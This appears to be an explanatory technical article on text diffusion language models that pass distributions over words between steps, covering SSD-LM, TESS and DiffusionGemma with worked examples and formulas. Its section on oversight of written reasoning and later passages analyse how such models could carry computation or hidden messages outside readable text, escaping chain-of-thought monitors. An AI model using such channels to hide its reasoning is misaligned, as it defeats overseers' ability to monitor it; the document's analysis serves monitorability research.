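# Text diffusion models whose intermediate states are distributions over words

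## Text generation with distributions over words

A text diffusion model is a language model that writes a passage by starting from noise and refining the whole passage over a series of steps. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and do not revise earlier tokens. A diffusion model works on every position at every step, and any position can change until the end. Often, each step passes the next a draft made of tokens, many of them still wrong. Some models instead pass on, for each position, a number for every token in the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can use.

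In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026) traces the first attempts at text diffusion to 2021, when researchers corrupted the tokens themselves. In 2022, many models instead added noise to lists of numbers. After 2023, almost all new work went back to tokens. Dieleman suspects this was partly because one of the numerical models had trained 64 times less efficiently than an autoregressive one. The numerical approach returned in 2026, which he thinks is mainly because developers can more easily compress its many steps into a few.

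### Logits, probabilities and embeddings

At each position a language model computes one score per token in the vocabulary. Such a score is a logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns a list of logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_N))

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, *open*, *ajar*, *stuck* and *shut*, and the model has to complete "The gate is …". Let the logits be 2.71, 2.01, 0.41 and 0. Their exponentials are about 15, 7.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 25, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

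The set of all such probability lists is the simplex, which Richemond, Dieleman and Doucet (2022) define in *Categorical SDEs with Simplex Diffusion* as the set of vectors whose entries are zero or more and sum to one. With two tokens the simplex is a line segment, with three a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. Each corner is a distribution that puts all the probability on one token, so finished text is at a corner in every position. All other points represent some uncertainty about which token belongs there.

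Inside the network, tokens are vectors. An embedding table holds one vector for each token, and a model that receives ordinary text looks up the vector for each token in turn. A distribution has no row of its own in that table. The usual solution is the expected embedding, the average of all the token embeddings weighted by their probabilities:

h = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_N e_N

At a corner of the simplex, this average is the embedding of the one token that has all the probability, so a network that accepts distributions also accepts plain text as a special case. Elsewhere the average loses information, because an embedding has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, and many different distributions therefore share the same expected embedding. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and embeddings of 2,816 numbers,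 according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which builds on the model.

### How diffusion works

Diffusion became established in image generation before researchers tried it on text. In training, the developer takes a clean example x₀, for an image a list of pixel values, and mixes it with random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov (2022), in *SSD-LM*, set out the standard recipe, which in slightly simplified notation is

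xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is the noise and t is the step, from 1 up to some maximum T. The number aₜ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows. When it has reached 0.25, for example, the mixture contains the clean data multiplied by 0.5 and the noise multiplied by 0.87. At step T almost nothing of the example is left. The network receives xₜ, usually with the step number, and training pushes its estimate of the noise towards the noise that actually went in. It can equally well estimate the clean data, since xₜ together with either of the two determines the other.

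Generation starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. The network predicts the clean data from the noisy state, a fixed rule mixes the prediction with slightly less noise than before, and the network then makes a new prediction from the result. One such pass is a denoising step. Karimi Mahabadi, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *TESS*, give a common form of the rule, with x̂ for the network's prediction:

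xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · (xₜ − √aₜ · x̂) / √(1 − aₜ)

The fraction at the end is the noise that xₜ must contain if the prediction x̂ is right. Using it carries part of the old state xₜ directly into the new one. Other rules replace it with fresh random noise, so information from earlier steps reaches the new state only through x̂.

The carried state is everything that one denoising step passes to the next. In the plain procedure, it is only xₜ₋₁. Many text models add self-conditioning, which gives the network its own previous prediction as an extra input, so the carried state also includes that prediction. Dieleman reports that self-conditioning improves text models so much that nearly everyone uses it, although nobody quite knows why it helps text more than images.

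### What the intermediate state can be

Gaussian noise can be added to pixels because they are already numbers, but not directly to a word such as *gate*. Researchers have dealt with this in three ways.

Most recent models corrupt text by replacing tokens with a special mask symbol, and learn to fill the gaps. DiffusionGemma uses random tokens instead. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) defines its fully corrupted state as a "canvas" in which every token is drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary. At each step, the model keeps its most confident predictions and puts new random tokens in the remaining positions.

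Anyone can read such a state, but its tokens keep little of what the network has just computed. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (Deschenaux, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss "information collapse". In the gate example, the network predicts probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, the sampler draws *open*, and the next step receives only *open*, with no sign that *ajar* came second. A position that stays masked passes on even less, because the mask symbol is the same whatever the network predicted there.

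**Noisy embeddings.** Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, replaced each word with its embedding and added noise to that vector, which let them use the diffusion method for images with few changes. Each final vector has to be rounded to the most probable word, but in practice the vectors did not settle on single words. Li and colleagues changed the training objective so that the network predicts the clean vector at every noise level. They also introduced a "clamping trick" for generation, which moves each intermediate prediction to the nearest word embedding before adding the noise back. Clamping reduces rounding errors, but it also discards any other information in the predicted vector, much as sampling a token does.

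In some models, the state at each position is a distribution or a vector of logits over the vocabulary, with one entry for every token. Richemond and colleagues proposed a noise process that stays on the simplex, and SSD-LM, from the same year, adds Gaussian noise to logits. The distinction between these methods and embedding methods is partly a matter of convention. Dieleman counts SSD-LM among the embedding methods because a one-hot vector is also a vector that represents a word. The practical difference is that each coordinate of a distribution or logit vector corresponds to a specific token, whereas a single coordinate of a learned embedding usually has no identifiable meaning.

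Researchers had two main reasons for using distributions over words as intermediate states. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues cite the rounding problem. A model that works over the vocabulary throughout needs no extra step to convert diffused embeddings into words, because the most likely token is the one with the largest entry. The other reason is to preserve uncertainty. A distribution can give probability to both *open* and *ajar* until the rest of the sentence determines which fits, and Deschenaux and colleagues designed their models so that this uncertainty can carry over from one denoising step to the next.

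Storing a full distribution at each of the 256 positions in DiffusionGemma's canvas would take 67 million numbers, while a draft in tokens takes 256. Richemond and colleagues also ran into a statistical problem with large vocabularies. After they added noise, the rank of the correct token varied enormously, with extreme outliers. Dieleman, a coauthor, writes that they dropped the method because it seemed to scale poorly, and that most successes of simplex diffusion have come in biology, where DNA has an alphabet of four letters and proteins have one of about 22.

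The network's estimate of the clean word is its output, a list over the vocabulary that is separate from the noisy state, which is partly random. Richemond and colleagues caution that reading an entry of 0.30 for *shut* in the noisy state as the probability that the clean word is *shut* is good for intuition but not rigorous. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how often the noise process would turn *shut* into this particular state and on how common *shut* is, so the entry alone does not give it.

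### Two distributions with the same top word

Suppose the model could pass on either of two distributions for the missing word in "The gate is …". The embeddings in the table are invented and have only two numbers each.

| Word | Distribution A | Distribution B | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.60 | 0.60 | (2, 0) |
| ajar | 0.30 | 0.04 | (1, 1) |
| stuck | 0.06 | 0.06 | (0, 2) |
| shut | 0.04 | 0.30 | (−2, 0) |

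The top word, the token with the highest probability, is *open* in both distributions, and its probability is the same. The entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is also the same, at about 1.39 bits, because B contains the same four numbers as A in a different order. A person who saw only the top word, its probability and the entropy could not tell A from B. But A describes a gate that is open or nearly so, while B leaves a serious chance that it is closed.

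The network receives different inputs in the two cases. The expected embedding of A is

0.60 · (2, 0) + 0.30 · (1, 1) + 0.06 · (0, 2) + 0.04 · (−2, 0) = (1.42, 0.42)

and the same sum for B gives (0.64, 0.16). Since a diffusion model computes all positions together, the difference can affect other words as well. If the passage continues "so we had to …", distribution B could raise the probability of *climb* at a later position while the gate itself still reads *open*.

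Replacing a distribution with its top word, or its few most likely words, is a projection onto words. Keeping the top two words would distinguish A from B, because A's are *open* and *ajar* and B's are *open* and *shut*. It would not distinguish A from a distribution that swaps A's last two probabilities, with 0.04 on *stuck* and 0.06 on *shut*. That swap moves the expected embedding only from (1.42, 0.42) to (1.38, 0.38). In a real vocabulary, the tail (all the tokens outside the most likely few, and their combined probability) has hundreds of thousands of entries, and its contents are much harder to judge by eye.

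The expected embedding can also hide differences between distributions. The vector for *ajar* lies exactly halfway between those for *open* and *stuck*, so a distribution entirely on *ajar* and one split evenly between *open* and *stuck* both have the expected embedding (1, 1). Someone reading the top words could tell these two states apart more easily than the network could from its input.

The arithmetic shows that people who read only the most likely words can miss some of what the model passes on. How much they miss in practice depends on which parts of the distribution a system passes on and whether the network has learned to use them in training.

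### Oversight of written reasoning

The question matters in practice because overseers of AI systems rely heavily on text. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text behind them. Monitorability is, roughly, how well an observer can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) describes such oversight as promising but fragile, and asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

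An autoregressive model can do a long series of dependent calculations only by writing tokens and reading them back, so its text is a reasonable place to look for its reasoning. A diffusion model that passes distributions between steps can also do them through those distributions. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied DiffusionGemma, which passes on both its canvas of tokens and the expected embedding of its latest distribution at each position. They note that the model can therefore consider several options for one token without any of this showing in its chain of thought.

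Opinions differ on how worrying that is. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a paper on measuring how much hidden computation a model can do, records a suspicion that text diffusion models will reason much less legibly than autoregressive ones. One reason for less concern is that each entry in a distribution over words corresponds to a specific token, unlike the entries of an arbitrary hidden vector. If the few likeliest tokens account for nearly everything that the next step uses, a monitor could read those in place of a finished sentence.

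## SSD-LM: noise added to logits, one block at a time

SSD-LM (Semi-autoregressive Simplex-based Diffusion Language Model) represents each position with 50,265 numbers, one for each token in its vocabulary. In its best-performing settings, however, each denoising step passes only one token per position to the next step. Han and colleagues at the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University released the model in 2022 and published the paper at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

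"Semi-autoregressive" refers to the order of writing. The model refines a block of 25 tokens together, appends the finished block to the text and starts on the next 25. Finished blocks do not change. Han and colleagues chose this because a model that refines a whole passage at once has to know its length in advance. They worked over the vocabulary rather than learned embeddings so that existing text classifiers could steer the model without retraining.

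### From tokens to noisy logits

A fixed rule, with nothing to learn, turns each token into a list of logits. The token's own entry is +K and every other entry is −K:

s₀(i) = +K if i is the token, and −K otherwise

Han and colleagues set K to 5. In the four-word vocabulary of the gate example, *open* becomes (5, −5, −5, −5).

Each training example is a stretch of web text 200 tokens long. The procedure picks a random point in it, treats everything before that point as context, and adds noise to the next 25 tokens:

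sₜ = √aₜ · s₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · K · ε

Here ε is a separate standard Gaussian draw for every vocabulary entry at every position, so the noise has a standard deviation of K at full strength. The signal share aₜ follows a cosine schedule and, apart from a tiny offset, equals cos²(π/2 · t/T), with T = 5,000 in training.

If aₜ is 0.25, the clean logits for *open* shrink to (2.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5), and the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.3. Random draws of −1.0, 0.5, 6.2 and −3.1 would change the logits to (1.5, −2.0, 3.7, −5.6), making *stuck* the top word instead of *open*.

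The network is RoBERTa-large, an existing text encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters that reads in both directions. It receives the context as ordinary tokens. At each noisy position it applies softmax to the logits and takes in the expected embedding of the resulting distribution, together with a vector that encodes the step number. Its output is a new list of logits for each of the 25 positions. The training loss is the cross-entropy, the sum over the block of

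−log p(correct token | noisy block, context, step)

so training raises the probability that the network gives to each original token. Han and colleagues first tried the squared distance that is usual for images, but it did not work in a pilot study. They suspect that the lopsided +K/−K vectors were to blame.

Even a clean state looks far from certain to this network. The paper does not give the figure, but it follows from the formulas. With K = 5, softmax gives the correct word a probability of

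e⁵ / (e⁵ + 50,264 · e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.30

and spreads the other 70% evenly over 50,264 wrong words, at about 0.000014 each. That even spread adds almost the same average vector to the expected embedding whatever the correct word is, so the network can learn to discount it. How sharp a state looks is also a poor guide to how far decoding has got. By a rough estimate, the largest probability in a state of pure noise is typically around 30% too, with wide variation from draw to draw.

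### What a noisy logit means

Richemond and colleagues warned against reading a word's entry in a noisy state as the probability of that word. For SSD-LM, the correct conversion from entries to probabilities is short enough to derive in full, although the SSD-LM paper does not include it.

If the clean word is i, then entry i has an average of +√a · K and all the others have an average of −√a · K, each with noise of variance (1 − a)K². The likelihood of the whole state s under that assumption is proportional to

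exp(−Σⱼ (sⱼ − mⱼ)² / (2(1 − a)K²))

where mⱼ is the average of entry j. When the square is multiplied out, the terms sⱼ² and mⱼ² add up to the same totals whichever word is correct. Only the products sⱼmⱼ matter, and they come to √a · K · (2sᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼ), in which the sum over all entries is again the same for every candidate. If all words were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule therefore gives

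p(word i | s) ∝ exp(c · sᵢ), with c = 2√a / ((1 − a)K)

This is a softmax of the noisy logits with a different scale. Words with larger noisy logits get higher probabilities, and c controls how much the differences between logits affect those probabilities. In a real sentence, the context makes some words more likely than others, so each term has to be multiplied by the word's prior probability given that context.

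The softmax at the network's input uses c = 1 at every step. With K = 5, this scale is correct only when a is about 0.67, which is 39% of the way from clean text to pure noise. The correct scale is 0.14 at a = 0.1, where the input distribution is much too sharp, and 3.8 at a = 0.9, where it is much too flat. The network also receives the step number and can partly compensate, but only after the expected embedding has averaged the separate entries together.

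The posterior describes uncertainty about which word the noise was added to. It is not the same as the network's uncertainty at the previous step, although both are distributions over the same words. How much the two can differ depends on what happens to the network's output between steps.

### Three projections

Decoding starts with pure noise at 25 positions. At each step the network produces logits, and a projection turns them back into the +K/−K format of the training data. Han and colleagues tested three versions of this projection. Two use top-p selection, which keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. They work as follows in the gate example, where *open* has a probability of 0.60, *ajar* 0.30, *stuck* 0.06 and *shut* 0.04.

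| Projection | Entries set to +K | Result in the gate example, with p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | the top word | (5, −5, −5, −5) |
| Sampling | one word drawn at random from the top-p set | usually (5, −5, −5, −5), sometimes +5 on *ajar* or *stuck* instead |
| Multi-hot | every word in the top-p set | (5, 5, 5, −5) |

The procedure then adds noise again, at the slightly lower level that belongs to the next step:

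sₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · ŝ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · K · z

where ŝ is the projected vector and z is a fresh Gaussian draw. Han and colleagues preferred fresh noise because it encourages exploration, and in preliminary experiments the standard rule for images, which reuses the old noise, did not produce sensible text. At the end, the model outputs the top word at each position.

### What one step passes to the next

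Under greedy projection or sampling, the new state at each position consists of one chosen word and random noise independent of the earlier computation. A choice among 50,265 words can convey at most log₂(50,265), or about 15.6 bits. A block of 25 positions can therefore convey at most about 390 bits per step, even though its state holds more than 1.2 million numbers.

The tail of the state is therefore misleading. In the gate example, the network gave *ajar* half the probability of *open*. If the projection picks *open*, the next state begins with *ajar*, *stuck* and *shut* all at −5, and whichever of them ends up highest does so by chance. Distributions A and B, which agree on *open* but swap *ajar* and *shut*, give the same probabilities for the next state under greedy projection. Sampling preserves a faint difference, since B will sometimes produce *shut* where A would produce *ajar*.

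Strong noise lowers the limit further. Relative to a reference state in which every entry has the low average, −√a · K, choosing a word raises the average of one entry by 2√a · K, against noise of variance (1 − a)K². By a standard inequality, the information about the choice is at most the square of that shift divided by twice the variance, which is 2a/(1 − a) nats, or about 2.9 · a/(1 − a) bits. Halfway through the schedule, where a = 0.5, the state gives the next step at most 2.9 bits about the word chosen at each position.

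In these two modes, a record of the chosen words would therefore capture everything SSD-LM carries from step to step, except the finished text and the step number. This is no longer true of models that use self-conditioning, which TESS added to this design. SSD-LM also reduces everything to plain tokens after each block. The next block starts from new noise and reads the earlier blocks as ordinary text.

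Multi-hot projection passes on more information because it conveys a set of words. A choice of ten words out of 50,265 can hold about 134 bits. In the gate example with p = 0.9, distribution A gives the set *open* and *ajar*, while B gives *open* and *shut*, so the next step receives different inputs. Small differences in the tail can also change the set. When p is 0.95, swapping the 0.06 on *stuck* with the 0.04 on *shut* changes which of the two is included. The projection still discards the words' order and exact probabilities, since every word in the set gets the same +5. When the network spreads probability widely, a high p can also admit many words, and a reader who saw only the first few would not know which others were in the set.

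### When the chosen word becomes visible

An observer who looked at the noisy state, without a record of the choices, would often see the wrong words. Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion Duality*, derived how often the top entry of a noisy one-hot vector is still the original word. Adapted to SSD-LM's +K and −K, the probability is

P = ∫ φ(z − m) · Φ(z)^(V−1) dz, with m = 2√(a / (1 − a))

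where V is the size of the vocabulary, φ is the bell curve and Φ(z) is the chance that a Gaussian draw falls below z. In units of the noise, m is how far the chosen word's entry stands above the others on average. The formula adds up, over every height z that this entry might reach, the chance that all the other V − 1 entries are lower. K has dropped out, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

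With 50,265 tokens, P falls to one half when a is about 0.82, which on the cosine schedule is 28% of the way from clean text to pure noise. Decoding runs from noise to text, so for roughly the first 72% of the steps, the top word at a given position is more likely than not to be wrong. Sahoo and colleagues also found that when the original word is no longer the top word, every other word is equally likely to replace it. Taking the top word at each position of an SSD-LM state therefore gives the same kind of text as replacing some tokens with random ones, which is how DiffusionGemma corrupts its canvas.

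We can check the formulas above against a 2,500-step decoding run printed by Han and colleagues. The prompt is about a spacecraft that will end its life by plunging into Saturn's atmosphere. For ten steps, they list the top words of the network's prediction beside the top words of the noisy state made from it. The middle columns of the table below come from the formulas, and the last column counts the positions where the two printed lists agree.

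| Step | Signal share a | Limit on information about the chosen word | Chance that it is the top word | Agreement in the printed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.35 | 1.5 bits | under 1% | 0 of 25 |
| 900 | 0.71 | 7.2 bits | 15% | at most 1 of 25 |
| 800 | 0.77 | 9.5 bits | 28% | 11 of 25 |
| 700 | 0.82 | 13.0 bits | 51% | 12 of 25 |
| 600 | 0.86 | 15.6 bits | 79% | 21 of 25 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 15.6 bits | 97% | 25 of 25 |

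One run of 25 words can only roughly test the formula, but both show a steep change between steps 900 and 500. This is an example of a general difficulty that *Continuous diffusion language models* describes: when noise is added to high-dimensional vectors that stand for separate words, most noise levels destroy either almost nothing or almost everything, and the interesting part happens in a narrow band between them. Later models often adapt their schedules to spend more steps in that band.

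Before that band, the noisy column is a list of unrelated words. At step 900 it includes *serotonin*, *gameplay* and *Fargo*, and it shares only the word *most* with the prediction, which is already close to a sentence about an ambitious mission to distant moons. The state can still contain evidence about the previous choices, lower down the list. By the same arithmetic, the chosen word typically ranks about fortieth out of 50,265 at step 900, and a network that uses the context to narrow down the plausible words could make use of that. The printed run does not show how much the network relied on such evidence, because the prompt alone would suggest much of the same vocabulary.

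The column of predictions is readable throughout, but the early predictions have little content. At step 2,500 nearly every word is *the*, which is the safest guess when the state holds no information. The first words on the subject appear around step 1,300. At step 800 the draft begins "is all about Saturn", which is not in the final text. By step 700 it opens with "will allow", and the scientists mentioned in the final version appear at step 600. From step 500 to the end, only one word of the printed text changes, from *understanding* to *observations*.

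A more serious gap is that this column shows the top word of each prediction, while the run used sampling with p = 0.99, so the word passed on was drawn at random from nearly the whole distribution. Early in the run, when the distribution was broad, that word must often have differed from the top word. The published trajectory therefore omits the chosen words, which alone carry information from each step to the next. They would be easy to log, although in the early steps they would probably look more erratic than the printed predictions.

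### Steering with a classifier

Because SSD-LM works over the vocabulary, an outside classifier that uses the same tokens can read its unfinished text. Han and colleagues used this to control sentiment. At every step, the classifier takes in the network's predicted distribution as an expected embedding and estimates how well the text fits a target, such as "positive". Calculus then gives the gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each logit would raise that estimate. The procedure adds the gradient to the logits before the projection:

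new logits = logits + λ · gradient

where λ sets the strength of the control. In the gate example the logits are 2.71, 2.01, 0.41 and 0. If the classifier's push adds 1 to *ajar* and nothing to the other words, *ajar* reaches 3.01 and overtakes *open*.

The carried state then reflects the classifier's adjustment as well as the network's prediction. Greedy projection and sampling both choose one word per position, so the adjustment can affect the next state only through that choice. Under greedy projection, an adjustment that does not change the top word has no effect on the next state. If it does change the top word, the result is the same as if the language model had ranked that word first on its own, and distinguishing the two cases requires the logits from before and after the adjustment.

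Han and colleagues used SSD-LM to generate 20 continuations aimed at positive sentiment and 20 aimed at negative sentiment for each of 15 short prompts, 600 in all. They guided generation with an existing classifier trained on Twitter posts and evaluated the results with a different one trained on Yelp reviews. The second classifier detected the intended sentiment in 94.1% of the 50-token continuations. Mix and Match, the only other method in the comparison that could use ready-made classifiers, reached 68.6%. GeDi, which needs a language model trained specially for the attribute, reached 99.2%, but its text was much less fluent. SSD-LM did worse on shorter texts, with 79.3% at 12 tokens and 88.0% at 20.

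Measured by the guiding classifier, SSD-LM's success at 50 tokens was 99.0%, higher than under the independent judge. Some of the steering evidently improved only the guiding classifier's score. Raising λ increased the judge's score but made the text less fluent.

### Text quality, speed and the cost of passing on several words

The main test of quality compared SSD-LM with three sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's autoregressive model from 2019, which was trained on similar data. Han and colleagues took the openings of 1,000 held-out web texts and had each model write five continuations of each opening. They scored the continuations with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones, up to a maximum of 100. They also measured perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Dull, repetitive text has low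 perplexity, so the best value is the one closest to that of human writing.

| Continuations of 50 tokens | Parameters | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | – | 100 | 17.75 |
| GPT-2 XL, best setting | 1.6 billion | 97.03 | 10.33 |
| SSD-LM, sampling with p = 0.99, 1,000 steps | 0.4 billion | 97.89 | 30.68 |
| SSD-LM, sampling with p = 0.9, 2,500 steps | 0.4 billion | 96.46 | 20.56 |

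SSD-LM had a higher MAUVE score than GPT-2 XL with a quarter of the parameters, and in its second setting its perplexity was closer to that of human text. The lead in MAUVE is small, since the score of GPT-2 Large, the middle model, varied by ±0.78 across random seeds, nearly as much as the gap between SSD-LM and GPT-2 XL. Han and colleagues also chose SSD-LM's best results from more settings, with two projections at eight values of p and more than one number of steps, compared with four settings for GPT-2. SSD-LM therefore seems to have roughly matched GPT-2 on this test, a new result for a diffusion model at the time.

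SSD-LM's advantage over Diffusion-LM, the embedding-based model of Li and colleagues, was much larger. After training on the same collection of short stories, SSD-LM scored 87.22 on MAUVE and Diffusion-LM scored 46.11. But SSD-LM started from the weights of BERT, an existing text encoder, while Diffusion-LM started from scratch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of working over the vocabulary. When Han and colleagues started Diffusion-LM from BERT's weights too, its output degenerated and its score fell to 0.4.

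SSD-LM was also slow. With 1,000 steps, it took 25 seconds to generate a block of 25 tokens. Training was inefficient because the network learned from only the 25 tokens in each example's noisy block, while an autoregressive model learns from every token in the text. A larger successor, SSD-2, followed within a year. *David helps Goliath* (2023) describes how a large general SSD-2 model and a small specialised one can generate text together. In 94 comparisons with a similar pairing of autoregressive OPT models, human judges preferred the SSD-2 pair's text 43 times and the OPT pair's 25 times.

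After comparing projections, Han and colleagues concluded that it is better to commit each intermediate state to a single word per position. Multi-hot projection, the only version that keeps more than one candidate per position, did worse overall than sampling. The three best settings for 50-token continuations all used sampling with p between 0.9 and 0.99. As p approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy projection, which lowers perplexity but makes the text very repetitive.

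Han and colleagues gave a likely explanation, which is that the network had been trained only on clean states with exactly one entry at +5. Multi-hot projection also changes the input probabilities. When two words are at +5, a clean state gives each of them 23% of the probability, compared with 30% for a single word. The result therefore does not show that second choices are useless to a network trained to receive them, and Han and colleagues suggested that multi-hot projection might still work if the training data used the same format.

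## TESS and TESS 2: whole passages and feedback of the last prediction

TESS (Text-to-text Self-conditioned Simplex Diffusion) adds noise to logits as SSD-LM does, but it refines the whole output at once and gives the network its own previous prediction as an extra input. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues released it in 2023, and a much larger successor, TESS 2, followed in 2025.

In SSD-LM, the chosen words reach the next step only under noise, which hides most of them until late in the run. TESS also passes on a noise-free copy of the last prediction as the extra input. If that copy contains the full list of logits, rather than only the top word at each position, unlikely words can carry information from step to step. The notation in the two papers allows either reading.

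### Refining the whole output at once

TESS can change every position in the passage at every step, whereas SSD-LM generates text in blocks. For a 120-token summary, the noisy state in TESS holds about six million logits.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues added padding tokens to the end of every training text until all had the same length. The network learns to predict padding like any other token, so users can set a maximum length without knowing the exact length in advance, and the network fills the unused part with padding. On news summaries, the lengths of the generated texts followed roughly the same distribution as those of the human-written ones.

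TESS takes most of the rest of its design from SSD-LM, including the +5/−5 format, the cosine schedule and the cross-entropy loss. It always uses greedy projection, which keeps only the top word at each position, and then adds noise by the same formula as SSD-LM. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe this as treating the prediction as the true text and corrupting it again, a little less than before. If so, the noise is fresh, and the new state keeps only the top word at each position from earlier computation. However, their appendix derives the formula from a standard rule whose last term is the network's estimate of the noise in the old state. An implementation that kept this term would also carry part of the old state forward.

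### Averaging the noisy state with the last prediction

At the next step, TESS converts the noisy state and the previous prediction into probabilities and averages them:

p = ½ · (softmax(noisy state) + softmax(previous prediction))

The network receives the expected embedding of this average.

In the gate example, suppose the previous step predicted distribution A, with 0.60 on *open*, 0.30 on *ajar*, 0.06 on *stuck* and 0.04 on *shut*. Projection keeps *open*. With a signal share of 0.25 and the same random draws as in the SSD-LM example, the noisy state is (1.5, −2.0, 3.7, −5.6), which softmax turns into 0.10, 0.00, 0.90 and 0.00. The table shows the average for A and for distribution B, which swaps the probabilities of *ajar* and *shut*.

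| Input to the network | open | ajar | stuck | shut | Expected embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy state alone | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | (0.20, 1.80) |
| Averaged with the raw prediction, A | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.02 | (0.81, 1.11) |
| Averaged with the raw prediction, B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.15 | (0.42, 0.98) |
| Averaged with the projected prediction, A or B | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | (1.10, 0.90) |

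Without feedback, the network's input at a position looks almost certainly like *stuck*, although the previous step selected *open*. Feedback restores *open* in every case, but only feeding back the raw prediction also preserves the difference between A and B.

The raw prediction also shows how sure the network was. Averaging halves each probability, so a word at 0.95 contributes 0.475 and a word at 0.40 contributes 0.20. A projected word always contributes about 0.15 with RoBERTa's vocabulary, because softmax gives the chosen word in a clean +5/−5 vector a probability of only 0.30.

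The expected embedding of an average is the average of the two expected embeddings, so the network receives a single blended vector and can't tell which part came from noise and which from the last prediction. Chen and colleagues introduced self-conditioning in 2022, and their original version concatenates the two inputs and passes them through a trained linear layer, which can learn to keep them apart. Averaging takes less compute and needs no new parameters.

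### Full distribution or single word

Read literally, the equations in *TESS* suggest that the network gets back only the top word. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues define the "model prediction" as the projected vector, written with a hat, and use the same hatted symbol in the averaging formula. But they also use "model prediction" for the unprojected output that the training loss compares with the correct tokens.

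*TESS 2* (Tae, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) is no clearer. It uses one symbol for the projected prediction in the sampling rule, the prediction fed back to the network, and the raw logits that its guidance method adjusts. It explains self-conditioning as giving the model "a richer signal about its own generative trajectory". That description fits a full distribution better than a single word, but it would be true of either.

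If the network gets back only the top word at each position, and the added noise is fresh, a log of the top words at each step would contain everything TESS carries forward except the step number, as a log of the chosen words does for SSD-LM. Self-conditioning would still make a large difference to the network, because it provides a clean copy of the word at every step. That copy can convey up to 15.6 bits per position, while the noisy state halfway through SSD-LM's schedule conveys at most 2.9 bits about the chosen word.

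If the network gets back raw logits, the log is incomplete. The size of the expected embedding then limits how much information the network can get back. This embedding has 768 numbers in the base version of RoBERTa that TESS used for text generation. At 16 bits per number, that is about 12,000 bits per position. The real amount is surely far smaller, because the network has to produce a sensible prediction rather than an arbitrary vector.

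The training method also makes the network less likely to learn to store hidden messages in the tail. The network sometimes trains without feedback. When it trains with feedback, it first processes a slightly noisier version of the text and saves its prediction, then processes the actual training state with that prediction as an extra input. The training signal from the second pass does not flow back into the first, so the network learns to use an earlier prediction but is not rewarded for making its predictions more useful to a later pass. Any information in the tail, such as *ajar* being a close second, is a by-product of predicting the correct word.

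During generation, by contrast, feedback is always on, so each prediction depends on the one before it. With raw logits, an unprojected chain of computation could therefore run through all 1,000 steps, although training never chained more than two passes.

### The gain from feedback

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained TESS separately for each task, starting from RoBERTa. For paraphrasing, they used pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning and measured BLEU, which scores how much the output's word sequences overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. TESS scored 30.2, compared with 22.9 for SSD-LM and 30.4 for BART, an autoregressive model of similar size. When generating questions from a passage, TESS scored 19.5 and SSD-LM 14.1. A version of TESS that started from random weights still scored 19.0, so the advantage over SSD-LM on that measure does not depend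 on pretraining.

The TESS paper evaluates news summaries with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a text shares with the reference. TESS scored 39.7 and BART 40.1. TESS did better at simplifying news articles than all the other models in the comparison, including the autoregressive ones.

To measure the effect of self-conditioning, TESS compares models trained without it, with the original side-by-side method, and with averaging. SARI, in the table, is a standard score for text simplification based on which words a system adds, keeps and deletes.

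| Version of TESS | Simplification: SARI | Simplification: BLEU | Simplification: ROUGE-L | Paraphrase: BLEU | Paraphrase: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-conditioning | 44.1 | 30.8 | 52.6 | 25.9 | 59.7 |
| Original method | 52.2 | 43.3 | 58.9 | 28.4 | 61.7 |
| Averaging | 54.2 | 40.8 | 59.3 | 29.2 | 61.2 |

Both methods are clearly better than no feedback. In simplification, averaging adds 10 points to both SARI and BLEU. The gains in paraphrasing are smaller, at 3.3 BLEU points. Even without self-conditioning, TESS scores 3 points higher than SSD-LM on paraphrasing, so its other changes account for a good part of its lead.

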